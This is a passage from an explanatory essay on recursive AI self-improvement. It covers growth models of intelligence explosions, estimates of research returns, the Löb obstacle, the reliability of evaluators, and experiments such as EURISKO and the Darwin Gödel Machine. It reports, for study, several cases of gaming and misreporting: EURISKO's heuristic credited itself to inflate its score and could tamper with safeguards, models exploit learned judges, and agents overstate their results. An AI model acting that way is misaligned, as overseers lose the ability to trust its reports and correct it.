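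Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose the generations last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by an astronomical factor. If the nth generation instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite. A singularity then follows even if the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on. Ord concludes that whether there is a singularity depends almost entirely on how fast the loop shortens.

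A step-by-step loop can therefore keep growing faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity, and Ord regards this as the default form of explosive growth. Some continuous equations do the same. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and they learn a little from one another so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, then A eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite.

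### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop with a shrinking generation time in 1985, and Ord uses it as a toy model. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals for decades. If AI took over the research behind this trend and ran on the computers it improved, each doubling of speed would make the artificial researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months. The total time would approach four years, when speed would become infinite. In the research equation, this is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0, with no crowding among researchers and no increase in difficulty.

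Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The first four doublings are unaffected and end after three years and nine months. The fifth takes three months, so after four years, when speed became infinite in the original model, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Speed then keeps doubling every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. After six years, computers are about 8,000 times as fast as at the start.

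The floor keeps growth from becoming infinite, but growth is still very fast by any ordinary standard. Ord thinks a floor of some kind is highly likely. AI research contains many loops of very different lengths. Designing the next generation of chipmaking machines can take decades, improving a model's pre-training takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research. A model that kept redesigning the software around it would probably find some improvements and then run out, unless something also improved the model.

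Eth and Davidson suggest that training runs could get progressively shorter, but Ord would expect them to reach some minimum length eventually.

If the generation time has a floor, an explosion might go through several phases. While people do all the research, A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine timescales and growth accelerates. Once the generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. This sequence assumes that each generation improves A by the same percentage. If each generation adds only a fixed amount, A grows linearly in the fast phase instead of exponentially.

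Repeated improvement could level off well below the highest intelligence possible. The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other kind of system running on the same chips, and the best silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data also leaves out a great deal, especially knowledge that people never put into words. Improvement could stall before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the system that started it. Two intelligence explosions might therefore end at very different levels.

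### The choice of scale

All of this assumes that a number A measures ability. As with chess ratings, the same progress can be exponential on one scale and a straight line on the logarithm of that scale, and nobody has established which scale measures the real amount of intelligence. People also disagree about what to measure. Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities, in which case a list of the tasks it can already perform would not measure its intelligence.

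Ord shows that the choice of scale matters less for whether there is a singularity than for whether growth accelerates. If A rises above every limit by a certain date, its logarithm does too. Someone who measures ability on the logarithmic scale might therefore disagree that growth is faster than exponential, but would agree about whether and when it reaches infinity.

That agreement breaks down if one of the scales has a maximum. For example, we could measure a system by the average time it works before making a mistake. As its mistakes become rarer, this time could go to infinity on a particular date, but that would mean only that the system's share of correct answers had reached 100%, which is a finite number.

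Ord thinks a popular measure of AI progress has this weakness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months. A model with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, which the test does not measure.

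We also cannot tell from a limited run of data how growth will end. Suppose that some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the first equation, a rising growth rate must lead to a singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would still be finite on every date. Ord accepts that high returns now are evidence of an explosion to come, but he thinks the evidence is limited because the returns may change later.

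### Estimates of the returns to research

Measuring efficiency avoids some of the difficulty with scales. Researchers can fix a level of performance and record how much computing power a system needs to reach it. If that amount halves, efficiency has doubled.

The history of efficiency then gives an estimate of λ/β. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). If that rate has been steady, the growth in research effort must have just made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so:

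λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, for example, the ratio of their growth rates would be 2. Progress would then accelerate if AI labour, which grows in step with efficiency, replaced the human effort.

The ratio shows whether the loop accelerates but not how sharply. A loop with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has the same ratio, 2, as one with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, but λ − β is 0.5 in the first and only 0.1 in the second. In the earlier table, the first loop reaches infinity after about 3 years and the second after about 15.

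Eth and Davidson compared rates of progress in several areas of AI and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI had found that the computing power needed to run a system of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which implies a ratio above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave a central estimate of 1.2.

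*Efficiency vs Capability* compares these figures with its own and with those from two other sources. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio for language models and computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated it for computer chess.

| Source | Area | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | several | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
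| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The estimates are also less independent than they look. Davidson and Houlden say their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier work.

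Counting only researchers as research effort is another weakness, because laboratories were also buying far more chips for experiments. If the chips contributed to the gains, their effect on the ratio depends on how fast their use grew. Cunningham and colleagues include them. They find that staff numbers and computing power for experiments both roughly tripled each year, and they assume efficiency tripled as well, which gives a ratio of 1. But estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. One figure they cite, which covers every kind of algorithmic improvement, is tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio to about 2.1.

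### Two calibrations from 2026

The ratio λ/β concerns efficiency alone. *Efficiency vs Capability* adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The calculation assumes that more of one kind of research work cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. With its baseline figures, if AI did half of the tasks and had unlimited computing power for them, research output would be at most about six times what the human researchers could produce alone. If AI did 90%, the limit would be several hundred times.

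Either condition can fail while the other holds. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to cover a wider range of work, without a growing population of artificial researchers to do it.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates the pace of automation from METR's time horizons and data on how long METR's test tasks take people. It calculates that each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. It attributes a little under half of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to bigger training runs.

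On these figures, automation is proceeding at about 3.5 times its required rate, while efficiency is improving at 1.07 times its required rate. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs. The paper warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain and come from past progress. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. Knowing its true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

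Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency research effort produces, how much ability that efficiency produces, and how much that ability adds to research effort. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. They put the first quantity at 1 and the second at about 6.5, so the third has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

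For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points over the period, so the reported increase is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the increase. They also think the effect of each point is growing.

The two papers are compatible because *Efficiency vs Capability* asks whether the loop would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it has already started to. A loop could fall short of the threshold today and pass it once AI does more of the research.

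Improvement could also speed up for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help much more with some parts of training a model than with others. The parts it cannot improve would then limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The equations so far assume that a fixed number of chips need not hold back an ever-growing number of artificial researchers, even though they would have to share those chips to run their experiments.

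Whether this is realistic depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for example by choosing them better or running them on smaller models. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits research effort, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion in each case. With σ above 1, λ must still be greater than β. With σ below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

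They tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They reasoned that if computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per employee. They therefore compared the ratio of research computing to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computing.

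In the first version, σ is 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. At that value, halving the price of computing relative to wages would lead a company to use about six times as much computing per employee.

The second version allows for the growing size of AI models. An experiment on a small model may be little guide to one a thousand times larger, so Whitfill and Wu count the experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. They now estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace these experiments at all.

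The two versions lead to opposite conclusions because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Over the decade, computing took a growing share of what companies spent on computing and staff. If they were buying computing power, which got cheaper, the growing share means they were using it to replace staff. If they were instead buying large experiments, which got more expensive, they apparently couldn't do without them.

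The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second equation, so only changes in staff numbers determine σ. The one-third figure is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

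The second version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis gives qualitatively similar results in all the checks they tried. They describe the first version the same way, but it is less stable than they suggest. When they calculated computing prices another way, its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1. Both researchers later joined Cunningham's team, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

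Eth and Davidson think there are plausible ways round the bottleneck, mainly because better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version shows when this would fail. If better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, and useful experiments have to keep pace with those models, the number of useful experiments stays the same. The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If the predictions stay accurate as models grow, a laboratory could learn a great deal without more chips.

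Chips could also limit what a laboratory gains from its discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that pre-training algorithms had improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year in the largest models but only 1.5 times in small ones. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which a model's capability equals the amount of computing used to train it multiplied by the quality of its algorithm, but quality counts only up to the amount of computing. If computing stays at 100 units, raising the algorithm's quality from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips.

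### Adding chips to the loop

Holding the number of chips fixed isolates the effect of software, but a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips, and AI can help design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research together, along with the economic growth that pays for them.

Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate when they reinforce each other. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Either loop would slow down by itself, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both software and chips improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

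In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5% of the work in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Ord's theorem still applies, so a literal infinity would require generation times that shrink towards zero, though a very sharp acceleration would not.

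Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself, assuming that AI has already automated AI research. The odds are roughly 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. If Ord is right about generation times, the loops with better odds are also slower, since software can change in seconds or months while a new way of making chips may take decades.

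## Whether a system can tell that a change is an improvement

In the growth equations, each step improves the system by assumption. In practice, an evaluator (a proof checker, test suite, learned judge or person) has to decide which changes to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. If the signal is wrong, the loop will accumulate mistakes as easily as improvements.

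It can be easy to tell whether a change improves a program with one task. An engineer can time a sorting program before and after the change. Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that general-purpose software is harder to judge, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. A model that now writes better code but worse essays has improved overall only if the code matters more.

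A system that can reliably tell which changes are improvements may still run out of improvements to find. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes the gains would stop.

### Improvement by proof

The strictest evaluator accepts a change only if it has a mathematical proof that the change is beneficial. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, around this rule. His paper *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for such proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that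 scores how well the machine does over its lifetime.

The proof searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite to the program now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

Before Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its program, it must prove that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search, which might turn up a better one later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and utility function. The proof also covers the effect on all later rewrites, so the machine needs no separate method for judging changes to its ability to improve itself.

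Some improvements should be easy to prove. Doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the short time it takes, and the machine can prove this without calculating the exact utility of either option. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It doesn't have time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry.

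Proving that a new program will be substantially more intelligent is much harder. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so a machine that requires such a proof before changing itself has to ignore some real improvements. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber replies that this theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. His reply is fair because neither result rules out a proof about a particular rewrite, but the machine still has to find that proof with the time and memory it has.

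The axioms are a bigger practical problem. To prove that a new training recipe will produce a better AI researcher, the machine would need axioms that imply the results of training, and nobody knows how to write them. If the axioms are wrong about the world, the machine could validly prove that a harmful change is an improvement. Schmidhuber lets the machine record its observations as theorems, partly because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. But past observations imply nothing about future results without further axioms.

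Later systems in this tradition use tests instead of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes earlier coding agents that edit their own software and build up a family tree of versions. Those agents concentrate on the versions that score highest on programming tests, on the assumption that a high score also predicts better modifications later. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates how well a version's whole line of descendants will do in the long run.

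### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose a program acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that finds proofs faster but uses the same system and follows the same rule. The successor seems obviously acceptable, but the program cannot prove that it is:

1. By inspecting the successor's code, the program can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe.
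2. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, the program also needs the principle that whatever T proves safe is safe.
3. The program does its reasoning in T, so it has to prove this principle in T.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if T is consistent and capable of basic arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P itself.
5. The program therefore can't approve the successor's actions in general. It would have to prove each one safe beforehand.

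The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T can prove "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, and let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P". If T proves L, it can also prove that it has proved L, and P follows from the two together. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if T proves L, then T proves P. By the supposition, it can then prove that if T proves L, then P. That sentence is L, so T has proved L, and therefore P. Since P could be "0 = 1", if T could prove "if T proves P, then P" for every P, it would prove falsehoods.

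Checking every action beforehand would defeat the purpose of building a more capable successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) repeats Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that the original system should not have to predict what its successor will do. The program could instead give its successor a weaker logic, which T can prove sound, but then each generation would have a weaker logic than the last.

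Other researchers have tried changing the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a nonstandard notion of when a system may assert something. It also mentions the cruder option of forbidding a machine to rewrite certain parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements.

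A simpler approach is to settle for probability. Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents which maximise expected utility have no reason to modify themselves. The proofs assume that the environment rewards agents for what they do, not how they think. One proof also assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against one another, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Even if these assumptions hold, an agent with no reason to change itself may be unable to recognise a better successor.

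The Löb obstacle therefore rules out one kind of certainty, but a system can still gather plenty of evidence that a change is an improvement. Someone who cannot prove that a new calculator is reliable can still test it on a thousand sums. The obstacle matters more to people who want a guarantee that a system's successors will keep its values than to people asking whether capability can rise.

### Loops with an exact outside check

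When a Go program plays against itself, the rules determine who wins, so the program cannot raise its score by overestimating its own play. Training then makes the winning side's choices more likely in future games.

The same rules limit the loop. They determine only which side won at Go, and a system that plays perfectly has nothing more to learn from them.

Developers have extended self-play to language models. Chen and colleagues describe R-Zero, a system in which a "challenger" sets problems at the edge of what a "solver" can do. Both start from the same model, and people supply no problems. Methods like this work well when a program can check the answers. But the challenger may settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward, and the solver then runs out of new things to learn.

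Proof checkers, the most reliable evaluators in use, are programs that accept a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the rules. Developers can therefore train a model on the proofs that pass without ever rewarding a false one. A proof checker's task is much easier than a Gödel machine's, because it only has to confirm the theorem, not that the program that found it has improved. Developers can judge whether the program has improved by counting how many new theorems the retrained model proves. The checker cannot be used to judge whether those theorems were worth proving, or to check a claim about a drug or a market that nobody has turned into mathematics.

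Tests of computer code are less exact, since an incorrect program can pass all of them. Even a correct signal does not guarantee stable learning. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Lin, who trained models to write code using a simple reward that a computer could verify. Success rates rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero. Two common techniques that limit how much a model changes during training did not prevent this. A reliable test would at least reveal the collapse, so developers could go back to an earlier version.

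### When the system judges itself

Many tasks have no exact check, and the easiest substitute is to ask a model to criticise and revise its own answer. In an influential study that Chen and colleagues summarise, Huang and colleagues found that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. This is unsurprising, because whatever caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it. Liu and colleagues add that revision can help when the errors have been reliably identified.

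Revision can also improve the wrong thing. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Accuracy improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. The revisions moved each text towards what the revising model would have written, instead of correcting the draft's errors.

The Mirror Loop study, also in the survey, put models from three companies through ten rounds of self-criticism. Informational change between drafts fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round made the drafts change more again, which suggests that the models had been stuck rather than that they had reached a good answer.

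A system can sometimes judge its own work because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633, for example, is quicker than finding the two factors. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* that self-improvement comes from the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions. On this account, gains should fade as solving catches up with verifying. They fit their equations to experimental results to estimate where a model will stop improving.

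Developers can also train a separate judge to predict which answers people would prefer, or use another language model as the judge. Such judges agree with people about 80% of the time, according to Chen and colleagues, but they tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. Training can exploit these errors. Gao and colleagues found that when a model is trained hard enough to score well with a learned judge, the real quality of its answers rises and then falls. The 80% figure comes from ordinary answers, and a judge may do much worse on answers from a model trained to get high scores from it.

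The problem is worse when a model scores its own answers during training. Tan and colleagues found that if the reward depends on the model's confidence, training reinforces its most confident mistakes most strongly. Rewarding the appearance of success can also produce agents that overstate their results.

A model that trains on its own output without any check can undergo "model collapse". Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarest parts of the original data. To see why, suppose that a phrase appears in one sentence in a thousand, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A successor that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would then never use the phrase, and neither would any model trained on its output.

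Developers can reduce the damage by filtering the output before reusing it. But *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that choosing the best data requires a reliable signal of quality, which autonomous systems often lack.

### The ranking of evaluators

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loop. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, and no outside standard stays fixed. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed, from 2024 to July 2026, are about bounded self-refinement. They rank the evaluators as follows, from most to least reliable:

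| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal verifier | proof checker | covers only what people can state formally |
| Execution feedback | tests of computer code | incorrect programs can pass |
| Learned judge | model that predicts human preferences | makes errors that training can exploit |
| The model's own signals | confidence, agreement among its answers | easiest to game |

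The survey finds that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator is most reliable, but describes this as a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". One person classified the papers, and the survey could not include companies' unpublished work. The pattern may also exaggerate how much real improvement depends on the evaluator, because reliable evaluators make gains easier to demonstrate. If a model had become better at choosing research topics, for example, its developers would struggle to show it. The Mirror Loop study is better evidence that evaluators matter, because adding a check changed what the models did.

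The ranking also assumes that someone has already chosen what to aim for. Choosing a goal is a large part of research judgement, which remains hard to automate. In the SoundnessBench test, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated, and were generally too optimistic. Chen and colleagues think it is harder still to notice that a question is no longer worth answering. A loop could keep improving its answers to the wrong question even if its evaluator is reliable.

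Some researchers are trying to improve the evaluator along with the system, for example by developing a program and its tests together. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this avoids self-confirmation. In one encouraging case they describe, an autonomous system spent several weeks improving a language model. Its internal score kept reaching new highs without any gain on an outside measure, and the system began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a change. It could detect the problem only because it had an outside measure.

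### Zenil's impossibility result

Hector Zenil argues in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026) that self-training must fail without new information from the outside world. He assumes that each model learns from a mixture of data, with a share α coming fresh from the world and the rest from the previous model. If each model learned the mixture perfectly, its error would be 1 − α times that of the previous model. With α fixed at 10%, ten generations would reduce the error to 35% of the original. With α at zero, nothing would correct the original error, and new errors from finite samples would make the model drift and lose diversity.

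Zenil first concluded that the same thing happens whenever α shrinks towards zero, which he thought a truly autonomous system would require. He and his co-authors withdrew this claim as too strong in a later version of the paper. The share can shrink to zero without this happening, as long as the cumulative effect of the outside data grows without limit. For example, if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1/(n + 1) of the original error is left after n generations, so the error shrinks towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error remains permanently.

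That calculation leaves out sampling errors, which may be small. If each model only resamples the previous one's output, diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ) falls by a fraction 1/N per generation, where N is the number of samples. With a million samples, losing half the diversity would take about 690,000 generations. Imperfect training could do much more damage.

Zenil also uses the fact that processing data cannot add information about its source. A model therefore can't discover new facts about the world by processing its own output, but it can become more capable without new facts. For example, the rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but a program given only the rules still has to learn how to play well.

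In the later version, Zenil accepts that self-play, proof checkers and experiments are not closed loops, and argues that what matters is whether an idea survives "a test whose outcome is not fixed by the model's own current beliefs". This is a much weaker conclusion than his original claim that a singularity is not near without the symbolic methods he favours. The mathematics shows that a system needs outside information, which a neural network could get from an experiment without those methods.

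### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a different limit, based on an idea of John von Neumann's. Von Neumann thought that machines below some critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. His design for a self-reproducing machine carried a blueprint of itself. The machine duplicated the blueprint, followed one copy to build a new machine, and attached the other copy to the new machine.

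Zhang and colleagues think self-improving software needs something similar, which they call introspection. The program obtains a description of itself, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the description. A standard theorem about computation implies that such programs exist. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that, in their formal model, only a system that starts with this structure can keep modifying itself without human help. They call this the "introspection threshold". They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", partly because the models have incomplete access to their own workings.

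The conjecture does not explain how a system could recognise an improvement, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the system can already evaluate the result of a change. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, and they acknowledge that crossing the threshold would not guarantee rising performance.

It is also unclear how high the threshold is. A system with access to the files that store its weights and training code could copy itself, alter the copy and run it, without simulating itself internally. If those files count as a self-description, the system may mainly need permission to use them to cross the threshold. If they don't, introspection still seems unnecessary, since people have improved AI models for years without fully describing how the models or their own brains work.

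### What experiments change

If a system can run experiments, the central assumption of Zenil's result no longer holds, because each experiment brings in outside information. Experiments also weaken the case for an introspection threshold, since the system can test an altered copy instead of simulating itself. The limits on proof remain, but they matter less for a system that acts on evidence. An AI system could train two small models with different recipes and compare them on new problems, as human researchers do.

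An experiment can mislead if it measures success badly, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one. It is even harder to test whether a new system is better at improving AI. The fairest test would be to give the old and new systems the same chips, data and time, have each build a successor, and compare the two successors. That would take at least one full generation, and it still wouldn't show whether any advantage would last into the next.

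## What self-improving systems have achieved in experiments

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs meant to improve themselves. The results are hard to compare because "self-improving" can describe anything from a program that edits its own code to a company whose engineers use its products. The important questions about each result are what improved, who or what judged the improvement, whether the gain helped produce the next one, and where progress stopped.

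### EURISKO

In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. It made small changes to short pieces of code that defined existing concepts, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which changes to try. For example, it could take code that recognised a set of sets, replace "set" with "list", and look for examples of the result. The method became less productive as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Lenat (1983) concluded in *EURISKO* that AM had failed because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

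Its successor, EURISKO, therefore applied heuristics to other heuristics to improve its own methods of discovery. One of its rules was that any operation that had often succeeded was worth generalising. EURISKO applied this rule to another heuristic, changing an "and" in that heuristic's conditions to an "or" so that it would apply more often. The new version was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it and added a rule against making that kind of change.

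At first nearly all the new heuristics were useless. A single heuristic could contain more than a page of code, and an arbitrary change to code that long usually breaks it. Over six years Lenat divided the heuristics into small, labelled parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and useful variants began to appear.

EURISKO did best at a war game called Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. It simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into design rules, which guided the next fleets. After 1,300 hours of computing it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of its opponents brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new fleet, designed partly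 with general heuristics from the year before, won in 1982.

Lenat supplemented the simulator's evaluation by going through the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%. Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm.

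EURISKO also found loopholes in its own scoring system. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, they could tamper with any safeguard Lenat wrote in the same way. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. In this case, self-improvement worked better when the program could not modify all of its own code.

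Lenat had also wanted EURISKO to rewrite the code that controlled it, but he reported that "this has always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to the program's poor grasp of programming. In elementary mathematics, EURISKO evaluated about a thousand new concepts over 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, but it produced no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Haase recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

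### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models can program much better than EURISKO could. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used them to build a practical variant of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Their system tests each change to its code instead of proving that the change is beneficial.

The system consists of coding agents. Each agent combines a language model with ordinary software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. The model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the software around it. A round of improvement has four steps:

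1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own performance on a programming test and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

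After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a test made from real bugs in public software projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had developed ways to view part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best.

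Zhang and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which the original agent made all the modifications. The agents it produced got better at first, but the gains soon tapered off. Progress continued for longer when improved agents made the modifications. This is good evidence that earlier gains helped produce later ones, because the two versions differed only in whether the agent making the changes could itself improve. In a second control, the system kept only its latest version, so a bad modification made every later one harder. Keeping an archive of earlier agents avoided this problem. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

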